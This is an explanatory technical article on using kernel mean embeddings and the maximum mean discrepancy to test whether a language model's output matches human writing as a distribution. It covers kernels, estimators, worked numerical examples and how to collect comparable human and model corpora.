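# Testing whether language-model text matches human text with kernel mean embeddings and the maximum mean discrepancy

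## What the test asks, and the terms it needs

A two-sample test is a statistical procedure for deciding whether two sets of observations come from the same probability distribution. Researchers can use one to check whether the output of a language model (a program that generates text after training on large amounts of human writing) matches what people write. In the kernel version of the test, a neural network turns each text into a vector. The test then summarizes each collection of texts by an average, called its kernel mean embedding. The distance between the two embeddings is the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. Whether this distance counts as large depends on how far apart two collections from the same source would be by chance.

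A distribution over texts is every text a source might write, together with how often it writes each one. Suppose one in ten customer reviews complains about late delivery, but only one in a thousand of a model's reviews does. The model's complaints may read well, but its distribution differs from the customers' because it produces them less often.

The difference matters to people who use generated text as a stand-in for a population. A pollster who has a model answer a questionnaire as 2,000 imaginary voters wants the right percentages, and would not get them from 2,000 sensible answers all near the middle of the scale. Simulated forum users raise the same problem. In *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) reviewed simulations in which language-model agents play the members of a society, and found that many studies relied only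 on subjective judgements of whether the behaviour was believable. The difference also matters for synthetic training data, because a classifier trained on generated complaints will do poorly on the kinds of complaint the generator never produces. Developers who compare text generators want a number for how close each one comes to real text. The benchmark *Open CDLM* (2026) provides one, the Kernel Text Discrepancy, which is a squared MMD between a generated and a real corpus.

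### One text, or the whole collection

The more familiar question is whether a machine wrote a particular text. *Detecting LLM-Generated Text with Performance Guarantees* (2026) describes a method for answering it. The method scores the text, compares the score with those of human texts in the same category (the user picks one of eight), and works out how unusual the score would be for a human author.

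The two-sample question is whether a set of texts written by people and a set generated by the model come from different distributions, when we already know which set is which. A positive answer doesn't show that any particular text was written by a machine. Two sets of human-written texts can also come from different distributions, as reviews of a budget hotel chain and of a luxury one do.

A collection of texts can differ from human writing even if each text in it passes for human. *Unifying Human and Statistical Evaluation for Natural Language Generation* (Hashimoto, Zhang and Liang, 2019) shows this with a small example. Suppose human writing consists of a set of equally common sentences. A judge who knows the set, but nothing about the model, sees sentences one at a time, half from people and half from the model, and has to name the source of each. The sensible rule is to answer "person"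 whenever the sentence belongs to the set. If the model reproduces the human distribution exactly, the judge is right about every human sentence and wrong about every machine sentence, an error rate of one half. If the model instead repeats a single sentence from the set, the judge still answers "person" every time and the error rate is still one half, so it doesn't distinguish the two models.

The judge fails because they don't know the model. Someone who had seen a few hundred of its outputs would notice the repeated sentence at once. The ideal measure that Hashimoto and colleagues define is the error of a judge who knows both the model's distribution and the human one. No such judge exists, so evaluators use human raters. The survey *Neural Language Generation* (2020) points out that raters typically get only a few samples, which lets them assess quality but not diversity. The same survey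 reports that even then, people had difficulty picking out machine-generated product reviews. Showing raters more texts at once helps only up to a point. In the experiments of *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation* (2020), crowd workers found it difficult to assess the diversity of more than ten responses together, and they tended to rate a varied set as less diverse when its quality was low.

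Hashimoto and colleagues also measured the effect on real systems. They lowered the temperature of several models, which makes a model favor its most probable words more strongly, and scored the output from 0 (a classifier can always tell human from machine) to 1 (it can only guess). For news summaries, the score based on human ratings alone rose from 0.58 to 0.92. When the classifier could also use the probability that the model gave to each sentence, the score fell from 0.53 to 0.26. Lowering the temperature therefore made single sentences look more typical but moved the output as a whole further from human writing. The models are old and the ratings covered only 100 human and 100 model sentences per comparison, but the mechanism does not depend on the age of the model.

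Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Comparisons*, found the same mismatch between evidence and question in intellectual property law. A court may need to know whether a whole body of work is distinctive, but the evidence it gets compares pairs of works. They cite research in which people distinguished AI-generated art from human art with about 58% accuracy, little better than chance. An MMD test clearly separated the two collections.

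More recent language models also repeat themselves. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, sampled 50 answers per model to each of 100 open-ended requests. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among a model's answers to one request exceeded 0.8, where 1 is the maximum. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, objected that nobody had collected human answers to the same requests. In their own set of 750 metaphors for time, from 15 models, 80.5% compared time to a river. But people have made that comparison since Heraclitus, and human answers might well show the same tendency. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that homogeneity is a comparative property, not that the models are diverse, and I think answering them requires human data.

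The *reference distribution* is the population of human texts that the model's output should match. Researchers know it only through a sample.

### A thousand reviews from each side

Suppose a team has 1,000 product reviews written by customers and 1,000 written by a language model for the same products. Each of the model's reviews is fine on its own, but after fifty of them a reader notices that nearly all are four sentences long, praise the product, mention one small flaw and recommend it anyway. The customers' reviews include two-word verdicts, furious paragraphs about a courier and a few about the wrong product.

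Real data can look much like this. In *Does a Large Language Model Really Speak in Human-Like Language?*, Park, Choi and Jeon (2025) had GPT-3.5 paraphrase guests' reviews from an accommodation booking site. For one short note about a basic, clean hotel, they print three paraphrases, each generated at a different temperature. Any of the three could pass for a guest's work, but all three contain "cozy" and "quick", which the guest didn't use. Three paraphrases of one note don't prove anything, but the same tendency over thousands of reviews would change the distribution.

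If the aim is to match the reference, a model should also imitate its reviews of the wrong product. The test measures likeness to the reference, including its faults. *Open CDLM* warns that agreement with a corpus can diverge from human preference when a generator avoids poor material that the corpus contains. A team that wants better reviews than customers write therefore needs a different measure.

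The team needs to measure degrees of similarity between reviews, because almost every review is unique and even two piles of purely human reviews would have almost no exact matches. An *embedding model* makes this possible. It is a neural network that turns a text, long or short, into a vector, which is a list of numbers of fixed length, so that similar texts get nearby vectors. "Died after a week" and "stopped working within days" share no words but should still get nearby vectors, while a remark about the colour should get a more distant one. Schaeffer and colleagues measured similarity with one of OpenAI's embedding models and found a median of about 0.11 between answers to unrelated requests. Answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72.

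After this step the test uses only the vectors, so it cannot recover any difference between texts that the embedding model has discarded. *Doubly Robust Deep Kernel Tests for Structured Outcomes* (2026), which includes experiments with embeddings of medical notes and film reviews, cautions that distinct texts can map to the same vector.

### Rejections, misses and power

The customers' 1,000 reviews are a *sample*, a limited number of draws from the reference distribution, and the model's 1,000 are a sample from the model's distribution. The team wants to compare the distributions but has only the samples. Two samples from the same distribution will differ somewhat, as the team could confirm by splitting the customers' reviews into random halves, so there would be some distance between the customers' sample and the model's even if the model were perfect.

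The *null hypothesis* is the claim that both samples come from the same distribution. To test it, the team works out which distances would be ordinary if it were true. The *p-value* is the probability of a distance at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. A p-value of 0.01 means that two samples from the same distribution would be at least this far apart about once in a hundred tries. People often misread the p-value as the probability that the model matches human writing. It also does not measure the size of the difference.

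Before running the test, the team chooses a level, often 0.05, and rejects the null hypothesis if the p-value is at or below it. A *false rejection* occurs when the test rejects even though both samples come from the same distribution, and the level limits how often this happens. A *missed difference* occurs when the distributions differ but the test does not reject. *Power* is the probability that the test rejects when the distributions differ. *Doubly Robust Deep Kernel Tests for Structured Outcomes* reports one experiment on oncology notes, with 1,500 observations and a level of 0.05, in which a kernel test had a power of about 83% and a false-rejection rate of about 6%.

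Statisticians call a false rejection a Type I error and a missed difference a Type II error. *MAUVE* (Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) uses the same labels for something different, the faults of a text generator. There, a Type I error is output that people would be unlikely to write, and a Type II error is plausible human text that the model cannot produce. In the standard reference on the kernel test, *A Kernel Two-Sample Test* (Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues, 2012), one sentence mistakenly defines power as the probability of wrongly accepting the null hypothesis. That probability is the Type II error rate, and power is one minus it.

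Power is always defined for a particular difference and sample size. With 1,000 reviews from each side, a test can easily detect a model whose reviews never contain complaints, but it may miss one that uses the word "sturdy" slightly too often. Gretton and colleagues give an example showing that every test has this limit. Applied to reviews, the example is a machine that stores one million genuine customer reviews and answers each request with one of them at random. Its distribution differs from the customers' because it can never produce a review outside its stock. Yet more than half the time, 1,000 draws will contain no repeats, and the team then has 1,000 genuine customer reviews, which no test could tell from a fresh human sample. A larger stock makes detection even less likely. A failure to reject therefore never proves that two distributions are equal, nor does it rule out plagiarism,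 since this machine only copies.

### The five steps

For the reviews, the procedure runs as follows.

1. Collect the texts. The two piles should cover the same products under the same conditions, so that a difference in topic or length limit does not pass for a difference between people and the model.
2. Embed them. All 2,000 reviews go through the same embedding model.
3. Compute the distance. A *kernel*, a function that gives the similarity of two items, supplies the similarities within each pile and across the piles, and the MMD combines them into one number. A repetitive model shows up at this point, because its reviews resemble one another more than they resemble the customers'.
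4. Build the *null distribution*, the spread of distances that chance alone produces. The team mixes all 2,000 reviews, deals out the labels "human" and "model" again at random, recomputes the distance, and repeats this many times. If origin made no difference, the true labels would give a distance much like the shuffled ones.
5. Interpret the result. If only about ten shuffles in a thousand give a distance as large as the real one, the p-value is about 0.01 and the team rejects the null hypothesis. Whether the difference is big enough to matter is a further question. A first yardstick for it is the same test on two separate samples of customer reviews.

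### Where the test comes from

The MMD belongs to a family of distances that compare two distributions through the averages of many functions. Zolotarev treated this family in 1983 as metrics with a ζ-structure. Müller (1997), in *Integral Probability Metrics and Their Generating Classes of Functions*, made a unified study of it and gave it its present name, integral probability metrics. Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2006), in *A Kernel Method for the Two-Sample-Problem*, built two statistical tests on the MMD, and their 2012 paper extended the work, with applications in neuroscience, bioinformatics and the matching of database fields. In 2021 Pillutla and colleagues compared machine and human text as distributions of embeddings, but they sorted the embeddings into clusters and used a different distance. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) used the MMD to test whether two bodies of text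 come from the same language model, and its test could detect that a Llama model had been trained further for a single pass on a small dataset. Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues (2026), in *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?*, compared seven models with human corpora in five kinds of writing, using counts of 67 linguistic features in place of an embedding model. Every model was further from the human texts than one human sample typically was from another. In July 2026 *ASK-NN*, which introduces a competing test based on nearest neighbours, described the MMD as a widely used statistic.

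## Mean embeddings, integral probability metrics and the MMD

The MMD is easiest to understand when texts fall into a few categories. Suppose a team sorts reviews into complaints about late delivery and everything else, and writes each complaint as the vector (1, 0) and each other review as (0, 1). Averaging the vectors from each source gives the proportion of its reviews in each category. In the earlier example, the complaint rates were one in ten for customers and one in a thousand for the model, so the averages are (0.1, 0.9) and (0.001, 0.999). The MMD for this way of turning reviews into vectors is the straight-line distance between the two averages, about 0.14.

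Gretton and colleagues show that, for any finite set of categories, the squared MMD is the sum of the squared differences in proportion. They add that this may not be the best statistic for such data. A category that makes up one in a thousand human reviews but that the model never produces adds only a millionth to the sum. Pearson's chi-squared statistic divides each squared difference by the expected proportion, which makes this category's contribution a thousand times larger.

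### Kernels and feature maps

Real texts rarely fall into neat categories, and the calculation above counts any two categories as equally unlike. A kernel k replaces the sorting with a degree of similarity, k(x, x′), between the vectors of two texts. This number must equal an inner product of features. That is, there must be a *feature map* φ, which turns each item into a vector of features, such that

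k(x, x′) = ⟨φ(x), φ(x′)⟩.

The inner product of two lists of numbers multiplies them entry by entry and adds the results. In the example with two categories, φ(x) was (1, 0) or (0, 1), so k is 1 for two reviews of the same kind and 0 otherwise.

*Kernel Mean Embedding of Distributions* (Muandet, Fukumizu and colleagues, 2016) gives an example for vectors with two entries. Let φ(x) = (x₁², x₂², √2·x₁x₂). The inner product of φ(x) and φ(x′) equals ⟨x, x′⟩², the square of the inner product of the original vectors. For x = (1, 2) and x′ = (3, 1), the features are (1, 4, 2√2) and (9, 1, 3√2). Their inner product is 9 + 4 + 12 = 25, and squaring the inner product of the original vectors also gives (3 + 2)² = 25. The second calculation doesn't require writing out the features, which is useful because there can be infinitely many of them.

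The *Gaussian kernel*, exp(−‖x − x′‖²/(2σ²)), has infinitely many features. It equals 1 for identical vectors and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by the bandwidth σ. The examples below use the form exp(−d²), where d is the distance between two texts. When each text is represented by a single number x, the features are e^(−x²)·√(2ʲ/j!)·xʲ for j = 0, 1, 2, …, but their inner product is a single exponential.

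Some reasonable-looking similarity scores are not kernels. One example is a score that is 1 for texts less than one unit apart and 0 otherwise. If this score had a feature map φ, then for three texts at 0, 0.9 and 1.8, the vector φ(0) − φ(0.9) + φ(1.8) would have squared length 1 + 1 + 1 − 2 − 2 = −1, which is impossible. A function k is *positive definite* if the sum of cᵢcⱼk(xᵢ, xⱼ) over all pairs is at least zero for any items xᵢ and any numbers cᵢ, which rules out this contradiction. Every symmetric positive definite function has a feature map, a result that Muandet and colleagues credit to Aronszajn (1950). A team that invents its own similarity score should check that it is positive definite, since otherwise the squared distance between two distributions could be negative.

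### The space of functions that a kernel generates

For any kernel, we can take the feature of a text x to be the function k(x, ·), which assigns to each possible text its similarity to x. For the Gaussian kernel on a line, this function is a bell-shaped bump of height 1 centred on x. Weighted sums of these functions, f = Σ aᵢk(xᵢ, ·), together with their limits, make up the *reproducing kernel Hilbert space*, or RKHS. (A Hilbert space is a vector space that has an inner product and contains the limits of its converging sequences.) The inner product of two of these functions is defined as the kernel value, ⟨k(x, ·), k(x′, ·)⟩ = k(x, x′), and the inner product of two weighted sums follows by multiplying out the brackets.

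Take the inner product of f with the bump at a text t. Multiplying out gives Σ aᵢk(xᵢ, t), which is just f(t). So

f(t) = ⟨f, k(t, ·)⟩.

This is the *reproducing property*: evaluating a function at a text is the same as taking an inner product with that text's feature.

The length of a function, ‖f‖ = √⟨f, f⟩, limits how large and how steep it can be. An inner product never exceeds the product of the two lengths (the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality), so |f(t)| is at most ‖f‖·√k(t, t), and |f(s) − f(t)| is at most ‖f‖·‖φ(s) − φ(t)‖. With the kernel exp(−d²), a function of length 1 stays between −1 and 1, and a function that rises by 1 between two texts only 0.1 apart must have a length of at least 7. The *unit ball* of the RKHS is the set of functions with length at most 1, which for this kernel are all small and smooth.

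### The mean embedding

Let P be the distribution of human texts, with x drawn from it, and Q the model's distribution, with y drawn from it. The kernel mean embedding of P is the expected feature,

μ = E k(x, ·),

and the model's mean embedding, ν = E k(y, ·), has the same form. The word "embedding" has two uses here. An embedding model turns one text into a vector, whereas a mean embedding turns a whole distribution into a single function in the RKHS. The value μ(t) is the average similarity between the text t and a random human text, so it is high where human texts are common. With a sample of m human texts, the team replaces μ by the average of m bumps.

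Mean embeddings are useful because they turn averages into inner products. By the reproducing property, the average of f over human texts is E⟨f, k(x, ·)⟩. The average of many inner products with f equals the inner product of f with the average, just as for ordinary vectors, so

E f(x) = ⟨f, μ⟩ for every f in the RKHS.

In an infinite-dimensional space, this exchange requires the expected value of √k(x, x) to be finite. It always is for the Gaussian kernel, because k(x, x) = 1.

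### Distances built from a class of functions

Two distributions are identical exactly when every bounded continuous function has the same average under both. This suggests measuring a difference between P and Q by looking for a function whose averages disagree. An *integral probability metric* is the largest disagreement within a chosen class of functions F:

γ(P, Q) = sup (E f(x) − E f(y)), over all f in F.

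The supremum, written "sup", is the smallest number that no function in the class exceeds. It is like a maximum, except that the functions may approach it without reaching it.

The class cannot include every continuous function. If two sets of 1,000 reviews have no vector in common, some continuous function equals 1 at every review in one set and −1 at every review in the other. The averages then differ by 2, even if customers wrote both sets. Gretton and colleagues therefore want a class rich enough to separate any two different distributions, yet restricted enough for the sample estimate to converge quickly as the samples grow.

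Each choice of class gives a different distance. Muandet and colleagues list several.

- All functions with values between −1 and 1 give the *total variation* distance, which many textbooks divide by two.
- All functions that change by no more than the distance between two points give the *Wasserstein-1* distance. It equals the least work needed to rearrange one distribution into the other, where work is the amount of probability moved times the distance it travels. For this reason it is also known as the earth mover's distance.
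- The unit ball of an RKHS gives the *maximum mean discrepancy*.

The table compares them in a simple case. The human distribution consists of two equally common texts, at 0 and 1 on a line. Each row has a different model, which also produces two equally common texts.

| Model's texts | Total variation | Wasserstein-1 | MMD with exp(−d²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.70 |
| 0.01 and 1.01 | 2 | 0.01 | 0.008 |
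| 1 and 200 | 1 | 100 | 0.71 |

In the middle row, the model's texts are almost identical to the human ones, but total variation is at its maximum because none match exactly. Real texts are nearly all unique, so total variation would be just as large between two samples of customer reviews. In the bottom row, one of the model's texts is very far away. The Wasserstein distance grows in proportion to how far away that text is, while the MMD hardly differs from the top row, because a similarity near 0 cannot fall much further. With this kernel, the MMD is therefore sensitive to whether some of the model's texts are unlike anything in the human collection, but hardly depends on how unlike they are.

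Muandet and colleagues also report that the MMD is at most √C times the total variation distance, where C is an upper bound on k(x, x), and at most the Wasserstein distance when the distance between texts is ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖. The MMD is therefore small whenever either of the other distances is small. Both bounds hold because the functions in the unit ball are limited in size and steepness.

### Why the MMD is a distance between mean embeddings

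A supremum over infinitely many functions is hard to compute for most function classes, but for the unit ball of an RKHS it can be derived exactly in four steps.

1. By definition, the MMD is the supremum of E f(x) − E f(y) over all f with ‖f‖ ≤ 1.
2. Mean embeddings turn both averages into inner products, so the difference is ⟨f, μ⟩ − ⟨f, ν⟩.
3. Inner products are linear, so this equals ⟨f, μ − ν⟩.
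4. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, ⟨f, μ − ν⟩ is at most ‖f‖·‖μ − ν‖, and hence at most ‖μ − ν‖. The function (μ − ν)/‖μ − ν‖ has length 1 and reaches this limit.

Therefore MMD(P, Q) = ‖μ − ν‖. (If μ = ν, every difference in step 3 is zero, and so is the MMD.) Squaring removes the functions from the formula altogether. Multiplying out ‖μ − ν‖² gives ⟨μ, μ⟩ + ⟨ν, ν⟩ − 2⟨μ, ν⟩, and each of these terms is an average of kernel values:

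MMD²(P, Q) = E k(x, x′) + E k(y, y′) − 2 E k(x, y).

Here x and x′ are two independent human texts, and y and y′ are two independent model texts. The formula adds the average similarity within each source and subtracts twice the average similarity between the two sources.

Suppose the average similarity is 0.30 between two customer reviews, 0.50 between two model reviews, and 0.35 between a customer review and a model review. The squared MMD is then 0.30 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.35 = 0.10. It would be the same if the 0.30 and 0.50 were swapped, which would make the model's reviews more varied than the customers'. A team that wants to know whether its model is repetitive should therefore also report the average similarity within each source.

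The function that reaches the supremum in step 4 is the *witness function*. Up to a constant factor, it is

w(t) = E k(x, t) − E k(y, t),

the average similarity of t to human texts minus its average similarity to model texts. It is positive where human texts are more concentrated and negative where the model's are. In the top row of the table, w is 0.49 at 0, where only people write, 0 at 1, where both do, and −0.49 at 2. Gretton and colleagues plot the witness function for a normal distribution and a Laplace distribution with the same mean and variance. The Laplace distribution has a sharper peak and heavier tails, and their curve, computed from 20,000 samples, is negative at the centre and in the tails and positive in between. On real texts, the same function can help find the passages that make two collections differ.

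### Characteristic kernels

A mean embedding is an average, so it can lose information about the distribution. A kernel is *characteristic* if different distributions always have different mean embeddings. With such a kernel, the MMD is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

The linear kernel, k(x, x′) = ⟨x, x′⟩, is not characteristic. Its mean embedding retains only the average vector, so its MMD is the distance between the two averages. Suppose half of the customers' reviews are complaints at 0 and half are raves at 2, while the model writes only lukewarm reviews at 1. Both averages are 1, so the linear kernel gives an MMD of 0, even though none of the model's reviews match a customer's. The kernel exp(−d²) gives an MMD of 0.88. Cosine similarity, a common way to compare text vectors, is the linear kernel applied to vectors of length one, so it fails in the same way.

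The polynomial kernel (⟨x, x′⟩ + 1)² retains variances and correlations as well as the average. But as Gretton and colleagues note, a polynomial kernel of degree two cannot separate distributions that have the same mean and variance and differ only in kurtosis, a measure of how heavy the tails are. For example, suppose one source puts half its texts at −1 and half at 1, and another puts three quarters at 0 and an eighth at each of −2 and 2. Both have mean 0 and variance 1, so the MMD is zero with this kernel, but it is about 0.68 with exp(−d²).

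*Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (Liu and Gandy, 2026) lists the Gaussian, Matérn and inverse multiquadric kernels as characteristic. Gretton and colleagues give a short proof that the Gaussian kernel is characteristic on any closed and bounded region, such as the set of vectors of length one. For any continuous function f on such a region and any margin ε > 0, the RKHS contains a function g that stays within ε of f. If the MMD is zero, g has the same average under both distributions, so the two averages of f differ by at most 2ε. Since ε can be arbitrarily small, the two averages of f are equal. This holds for every continuous f, so the distributions are identical.

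Even with this property, the MMD between two different distributions can be small. For kernels that depend only on x − x′, Muandet and colleagues relate the MMD to the Fourier transforms of the two distributions, which break each one into waves of different frequencies. The squared MMD adds up the squared differences between the transforms, weighted at each frequency by an amount that depends on the kernel. The Gaussian kernel gives every frequency a positive weight, so every difference counts. But the weight at frequency ω is proportional to exp(−σ²‖ω‖²/2), which falls so steeply that differences on a scale much finer than the bandwidth σ add almost nothing. Even an MMD of exactly zero means only that the vectors have the same distribution, not that the texts do.

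### The link to energy distance

Statisticians also have a distance of this form that uses no kernel. The squared *energy distance* is

2 E‖x − y‖ − E‖x − x′‖ − E‖y − y′‖,

with the same three comparisons as the squared MMD, but with distances in place of similarities and the signs reversed. In 2013 Sejdinovic and colleagues proved that the two approaches are equivalent, as Ni and Huo (2024) report in *A Uniform Concentration Inequality for Kernel-Based Two-Sample Statistics*: the energy distance is the MMD for a kernel built from distances. One such kernel is

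k(x, x′) = ‖x − z‖ + ‖x′ − z‖ − ‖x − x′‖,

where z is any fixed point. When this goes into the formula for the squared MMD, every term with z cancels and the squared energy distance remains. An energy-distance test on text vectors is therefore an MMD test whose kernel has no bandwidth to set.

### Two estimators and a worked example

The formula for the squared MMD contains expectations, which the team has to estimate from m human texts and n model texts. The *biased estimator* replaces each expectation with an average over all pairs in the samples:

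(1/m²) Σ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) + (1/n²) Σ k(yᵢ, yⱼ) − (2/(mn)) Σ k(xᵢ, yⱼ).

The first two sums include terms that pair a text with itself. The *unbiased estimator* leaves these terms out and divides by m(m − 1) and n(n − 1) instead of m² and n². The sum over pairs with one text from each sample stays the same.

Suppose the sampled human texts are at 0 and 1 and the model texts are at 1 and 2. With the kernel exp(−d²), where d is the distance between two texts, texts one unit apart have a similarity of e⁻¹ ≈ 0.368, and texts two units apart have a similarity of e⁻⁴ ≈ 0.018. All the similarities are as follows.

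| | Human, 0 | Human, 1 | Model, 1 | Model, 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Human, 0** | 1 | 0.368 | 0.368 | 0.018 |
| **Human, 1** | 0.368 | 1 | 1 | 0.368 |
| **Model, 1** | 0.368 | 1 | 1 | 0.368 |
| **Model, 2** | 0.018 | 0.368 | 0.368 | 1 |

The four pairs of one human and one model text have an average similarity of (0.368 + 0.018 + 1 + 0.368)/4 ≈ 0.4385. Without self-pairs, the average within each sample is 0.368, and the unbiased estimate of the squared MMD is 0.368 + 0.368 − 2 × 0.4385 ≈ −0.141. With self-pairs, the average within each sample rises to (1 + 1 + 0.368 + 0.368)/4 ≈ 0.684, which makes the biased estimate positive, at 0.684 + 0.684 − 2 × 0.4385 ≈ 0.491.

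An unbiased estimate of the squared MMD can be negative, even though the squared MMD itself cannot. "Unbiased" means that the estimates average out to the true value over many repetitions, so if the true value is zero, some estimates must fall below zero to balance those above it. The estimate in the example is negative because a human text and a model text are both at 1, which adds a similarity of 1 to the average across the samples, while no two texts within either sample coincide. If the samples were identical, with the model's texts also at 0 and 1, the estimate would be even lower, at −0.632, because two independent samples from the same source would normally be less alike than that. A negative value therefore gives no evidence of a difference, and the team should report it unchanged rather than round it up to zero.

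The biased estimate is never negative, because it is the exact squared distance between the mean embeddings of the two samples. With a characteristic kernel it is zero only if the samples contain the same vectors in the same proportions. Two sets of customer reviews practically never do, so the estimate is positive even when the sources are the same. Its average in that case is

(1/m + 1/n) × (E k(x, x) − E k(x, x′)).

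For a Gaussian kernel and an average similarity of 0.5 between reviews, this bias is 0.001 with 1,000 reviews from each side, or an MMD of about 0.03. With 100 reviews from each side it is 0.01, or an MMD of 0.1. A biased MMD of 0.1 can therefore come from bias alone in a small study, but would point to a real difference in a large one. A permutation test allows for the bias because its shuffled groups are the same sizes as the real ones.

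When the two samples are the same size, Gretton and colleagues also give a slightly simpler unbiased estimator. It pairs each human text with a model text and leaves out the similarity within each pair. In the example it gives −0.283 if the texts at 1 are in different pairs and 0 if they form a pair, so the result depends on the order of the data. The average over the two pairings is again −0.141. With thousands of texts the pairing hardly matters, but it can explain why two programs return slightly different values for the same data.

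### Why samples estimate the MMD better than the Wasserstein distance

The sample version of μ is an ordinary average of m independent features, and its error behaves like the error of any average. The expected squared distance between the sample average and μ is exactly

(E k(x, x) − E k(x, x′)) / m.

With a Gaussian kernel, the numerator in this formula is at most 1, so the typical error is at most 1/√m however many entries the text vectors have. Muandet and colleagues report that no estimator of the mean embedding can improve on this rate in the worst case.

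Gretton and colleagues use the same idea to bound the error of the biased MMD estimate. For a kernel with values between 0 and 1, and 1,000 texts from each side, the estimate is within about 0.25 of the true MMD with 95% probability. The bound is loose, since the MMD for such a kernel is at most √2 ≈ 1.41. But it applies to any two distributions in any number of dimensions, and it shrinks tenfold with 100 times as many texts.

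As a sample grows, the Wasserstein distance between it and its source distribution shrinks much more slowly in high dimensions. If n sample vectors are scattered through a d-dimensional region, the gaps between them are about n^(−1/d) wide, and turning the sample into the full distribution means moving probability across those gaps. The distance therefore cannot shrink faster than n^(−1/d), and for bounded distributions in three or more dimensions this is the general rate. Halving the error takes about 2ᵈ times as many texts, which is 1,024 times as many in ten dimensions, compared with four times for the MMD. Text vectors often have hundreds of entries or more. They may lie near a lower-dimensional surface, which would improve the rate, but the exponent would still depend on that surface's dimension.

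The advantage comes from the class of functions. The Wasserstein class includes functions with a separate small peak at every sampled text, and high-dimensional spaces have room for many such peaks. A function in the unit ball of a Gaussian RKHS can have many separate peaks only if each is low. The drawback is that the MMD can be small for differences that clearly increase the Wasserstein distance, as with the distant text in the table.

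The smaller the true MMD, the more texts the team needs to tell it from zero, even though the rate does not depend on dimension. Gretton and colleagues show that the smallest distance between mean embeddings their test can detect shrinks in proportion to 1/√(m + n), so detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many texts.

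## Collecting human and model texts that can fairly be compared

An MMD test can detect any difference that the embedding model preserves, whether or not the team cares about it. If a shop limits customer reviews to 500 characters and the model has no limit, the test may reject because of length alone. It may also detect differences in dates, the mix of products, bullet points, refusals, or a line of boilerplate that the website adds to every review.

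Such differences are common in published comparisons. In *Don't Trust Generative Agents to Mimic Communication on Social Networks*, Münker, Schwager and Rettinger (2025) had a model imitate politicians' posts on X. With prompting alone, its English posts were about 1.6 times as long as the real ones, but after further training on real posts the lengths matched. In *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025) found that word count was among the features that best separated machine replies from human ones on Reddit and Bluesky. But only the models had been asked for one-sentence replies, so part of the difference may come from that instruction.

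The remedy is to equalize the conditions under which the texts are written, without editing the texts themselves. If customers had a 500-character limit, the prompt should state it. If the model's reviews are still longer than the customers', the difference in length is a finding about the model.

### Choosing the human reference

"Customers" is too vague a population to sample from, so the team has to choose a website, a period and a set of products, and decide whether a customer with 300 reviews should count 300 times. Two studies from largely the same research group treated very active users differently. The 2025 study of X kept only the most active users, because its prompts needed several examples of each person's writing. Münker, Schwager and colleagues (2026), in *Next Reply Prediction X Dataset*, removed the most active users (1% of the English-language ones and 5% of the German)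 so that a few people's habits would not dominate. Both studies dropped posts with links, which the models could not open. Because of these exclusions, a model that matched the human texts in either study might still differ from X users as a whole.

Tari, Šereiva and colleagues (2025), in *Towards High-Fidelity Synthetic Multi-platform Social Media Datasets via Large Language Models*, used one collection of posts that shared a topic, the 2022 US midterm elections, and another that shared a type of author, registered Dutch influencers. Posts in the second collection differed greatly by platform, with YouTube descriptions containing 11 links on average and TikTok posts practically none. One of their prompting methods mixed example posts from several platforms, so its output belonged to no single platform, and a fair comparison uses human posts from the same mixture.

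If the human sample is narrow, differences caused by its writers' quirks can also be mistaken for quirks of the model. Gruber (2026) quotes a study in which *The Economist* compared its articles with versions written by models from four companies. To avoid mistaking its house style for human style in general, the newspaper also compared the models' texts with journalism from three other outlets and excerpts from novels.

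Reviews from before late 2022 are unlikely to contain chatbot prose, but the model may have seen them in training. Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026) warn in *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* that this kind of leakage is hard to remove even when the prompt hides identifying details. Newer reviews reduce that risk, but some customers will have used a chatbot to write them. Very old texts can also differ from model text because English has changed. For example, the fiction in CMU Statistics' *Human-AI Parallel Corpus* is out of copyright and so typically from before the 1930s, and a model's continuation in present-day English will differ from it partly because of its age.

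### Matching prompts and fixing the generator

Ideally the model gets the same information the person had. In *Next Reply Prediction X Dataset*, the model is given three earlier tweets with one user's replies to them, then a fourth tweet. Its reply is compared with that user's real reply to the fourth. The match is still imperfect if people had access to more of the conversation than the model, a problem Pagan and colleagues mention in their own data.

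For longer texts, researchers often use continuation. Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, gave models the first 500 words of a human text and compared their continuations with the human one. This method matches the texts on topic, genre and period. But the model also gets 500 words of human style to imitate, so the result may not hold for a model that starts from a one-line request.

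The wording of the prompt can change the result considerably. In *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2025), annotators rewrote the prompts to ask for a more human style, and people's accuracy at spotting the machine text fell from 87.6% to 72.5%. The system prompt, a standing instruction that the model receives before the user's request, also matters. Milička and colleagues ran GPT-3.5 with a one-paragraph instruction and again with ChatGPT's long default system prompt. In English, the texts produced with the default prompt were closer in style to the output of newer OpenAI models than to the texts produced with the short instruction. They found no systematic effect of temperature on style, but they measured average shifts in style, and temperature also affects how varied the output is. At temperature 0 a model gives essentially the same answer to a prompt every time, so sampling that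 prompt repeatedly adds no useful data.

A test result applies to a *generator*, meaning one version of a model with its prompts and sampling settings. A team that plans to use the model at temperature 1 should test it at temperature 1.

### Truncation, refusals and duplicates

Cutting every text to its first 100 words removes differences in length, but the test then compares only how reviews begin. This is reasonable when the embedding model cannot process longer texts, as long as the team cuts both sets of reviews the same way. Limiting the language model's output instead can leave its reviews unfinished while the customers' reviews are complete.

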